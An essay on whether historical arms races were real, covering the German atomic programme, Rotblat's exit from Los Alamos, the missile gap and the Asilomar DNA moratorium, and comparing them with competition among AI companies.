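In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022), a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, argues that the Allies were not in a race with Germany to build the atomic bomb. He says the Germans decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because they expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, also rejects the idea of a true race. He thinks the German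 choice was the normal one and the American choice needs explaining. One difference was that the Germans didn't fear an Allied bomb as the Allies feared a German one.

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and also controlled American intelligence on foreign atomic work. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes how his Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found six wanted scientists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The captives said little, but their letters and papers showed that Germany had not separated a useful amount of bomb-grade uranium and had only recently begun work on a reactor. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940.

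Goudsmit reported the discovery to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. Bush then met Eisenhower's chief of staff, who asked whether the army should speed up its attack, at the cost of more casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush answered that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if necessary. The discovery therefore helped with the decision about how fast to advance into Germany, but it had no similar effect on the American bomb project, and Groves had other uses for the bomb in mind.

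### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, part of a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

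The security officers had a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of it were invented. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

His colleagues therefore never heard his argument from him at the time, but that doesn't fully explain why they stayed. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Rotblat learned their reasons in conversations before and long after he left. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed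 that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Most scientists, he thought, had no such scruples and were content to let others decide.

Curiosity and careers are incentives, but the argument about Japan was a belief about the world, and news from Strasbourg could not refute it. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes Wellerstein's explanation that the project's purpose shifted gradually from Germany to Japan. A physicist who joined because of Germany could end up working on a bomb meant for Japan without ever deciding to. Rotblat didn't claim to be a different sort of person, and wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would not behave the same way again.

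### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of ICBMs by 1961, when the United States would have perhaps a few dozen. With that lead, the Soviets might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, believed this so firmly that he didn't join its generous retirement plan, because he doubted he would live to collect.

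At a panel transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan described the fear of a "bomber gap" that preceded the missile gap. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets flew the same bombers past foreign observers again and again, and analysts came to expect 500 by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories couldn't be building nearly that many. But nearly everyone assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first, so others concluded that it must be building missiles instead, and the forecast stayed at 500.

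The Army and the Navy made lower estimates, predicting only a couple of dozen Soviet missiles. According to Kaplan, few took them seriously because both services had an interest in a low number, since a high one would have brought more money to the Air Force. The economists' models of advice predict this kind of discounting.

Satellites settled most of the argument over the missile gap. By about March 1961 the Secretary of Defense and the head of the CIA understood that there was no gap, or that it was in America's favour. In a secret estimate that September, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. The Soviet Union actually had four missiles, and the United States had about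 40.

The United States later built 1,000 ICBMs. The historian Timothy Naftali told the panel that Kennedy asked his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many. The answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a big programme the next day and being ahead in four years. That worry had some basis. The same estimate that found no missile gap expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian counted 105 to 120 that October. Satellites showed only what the Soviets had already built, so they couldn't rule out a decision to build more the next year. Still, 1,000 missiles was a large force to build as a precaution against about 100.

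Naftali says the news did lead American officials to worry less about a Soviet attack and more about subversion in poorer countries, and to prepare for that instead. In October 1961 a deputy defence secretary also said publicly, in a speech, that the United States was ahead. Naftali and Belfield both think this humiliated Khrushchev and helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but it seems nobody suggested using it.

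### Whether earlier intelligence would have prevented the start

Belfield concludes from these two cases that people should make sure they are in a race before they speed up. He thinks the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile scare brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. He concedes that learning the truth in 1944 and 1961 didn't stop the build-up, but he thinks learning it in 1942 or 1957 could have helped.

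The dates make that look harder than it sounds.

| | Atomic bomb | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| Americans take up the race | October 1941 | November 1957 |
| The rival decides against a crash programme | June 1942 | About 1958 |
| American leaders learn how far behind the rival is | Late 1944 | 1961 |
| What the Americans do next | Finish the bomb and use it on Japan | Build 1,000 ICBMs |

In both cases, the Americans began work before their rival had decided against doing the same. Even a perfect spy in Berlin in October 1941 could not have reported such a decision, because nobody had made it yet. Better intelligence could have stopped the work only in its first year or so, when little had been done.

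There was a real opportunity for new information to stop work on the bomb, because full-scale work didn't begin until late 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain had the necessary evidence that summer and failed to share it. A Norwegian informant had reported that heavy water, which some reactors need, was going from Norway to only two addresses in Germany, one of them a research institute. That suggested the German effort was small and experimental. But it didn't show that the effort would stay small, and Roosevelt had already approved the American programme.

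The evidence would also have had to be very strong, because the fear was so great. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American bomb programme does 1 unit of harm whatever the Germans do, but prevents 20 units if they are building a bomb. It is then worth starting if the chance of a German bomb is above 5%. Even intelligence good enough to cut the estimated chance from 50% to 20% would not have changed the decision. If people had thought the programme itself did 6 units of harm, by bringing nuclear weapons into the world early, the threshold would have been 30% and the same intelligence would have been enough. Szilard's generation might therefore have needed research on the long-term harm of their own work as much as intelligence about Germany.

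A good forecast existed before the missile gap scare. The historian John Prados told the panel that early in 1957 the CIA expected the Soviets to have one or a few usable missiles in 1961, which was almost exactly right. Then the Soviets launched Sputnik. The agency later argued in its own defence that its estimates had contributed to the scare but hadn't caused it. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the impression that Soviet successes made on everyone, including the estimators. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing his spy planes.

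In another case Belfield mentions, the truth was public from the beginning. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it did. The Soviets assumed the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and at least partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

These cases don't show that races are usually imaginary. Another commenter objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases that suited him, and there are clear examples of the opposite mistake, underestimating a rival. In the case that is Houghton's main subject, American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not a general pattern, and his account works well as a cautionary tale. The stronger lesson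 may be about timing, since it was much easier to have doubts before the money and careers were committed.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. A colleague at another institution was alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts how another of Berg's students cloned frog genes in 1973 with two outside scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, without telling him. Because Berg had waited, his group lost the credit for being first.

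In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments. Scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. This is the best example here of people stopping because of an argument, since nobody had been hurt and the danger was only a possibility.

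The usual explanation, that little money or military interest was at stake, is only partly true, because Cohen had submitted the paperwork for a patent on the technique a month before the letter appeared. He and Boyer signed the letter anyway, and Stanford filed the patent that November, during the moratorium. But applying for a patent required no forbidden experiments, so they could pause without giving up their commercial position. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and everyone else was pausing too.

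Commercial pressure seems to have weakened restraint without ending it. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered this breach of the NIH rules and kept working with the results for several weeks. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the rules by making its insulin gene artificially.

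Military pressure is harder to judge because the moratorium's perfect record covers only open science. The organisers kept military uses off the agenda at Asilomar, and the Soviet biological weapons programme was secret.

The NIH also had leverage, because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. The researchers themselves would have been the first to fall ill. The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, when experience suggested that the danger was small. James Watson, who had helped to call for the moratorium, had turned against regulation as early as 1975, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The NIH took less than three years to loosen rules that scientists found irksome in response to reassuring news, whereas the United States barely cut its missile order after reassuring news about Soviet missiles.

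### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Belfield worried about a future government project, probably an American one provoked by fear of China. His cases fit such a project much better than they fit a start-up. Szilard had a better excuse than any AI founder, because he had reason to fear Hitler and war was about to begin.

Secrecy was also much less of an obstacle in AI. Rotblat couldn't tell his own colleagues why he was leaving, while Hassabis could email Musk. OpenAI's fear of Google and DeepMind wasn't the same kind of illusion either, because DeepMind really was trying to build AGI. Better information would have corrected Musk's forecast, but OpenAI would still have had a rival.

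The Manhattan Project had no investors and nothing to sell. Roosevelt could have ended it with an order, and the physicists would have gone back to their universities. Rotblat lost his reason for working on the bomb when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Similar news about a rival could give an AI company another reason to continue, because the company would have less need to hurry but also a bigger market.

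Belfield advises experts not to give up their power too easily, and says that leaving, or threatening to leave, can shape what happens. Rotblat left Los Alamos and spent the rest of his research career in medical physics. He could hardly have raised the money for another bomb project, whereas Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic after they left OpenAI.
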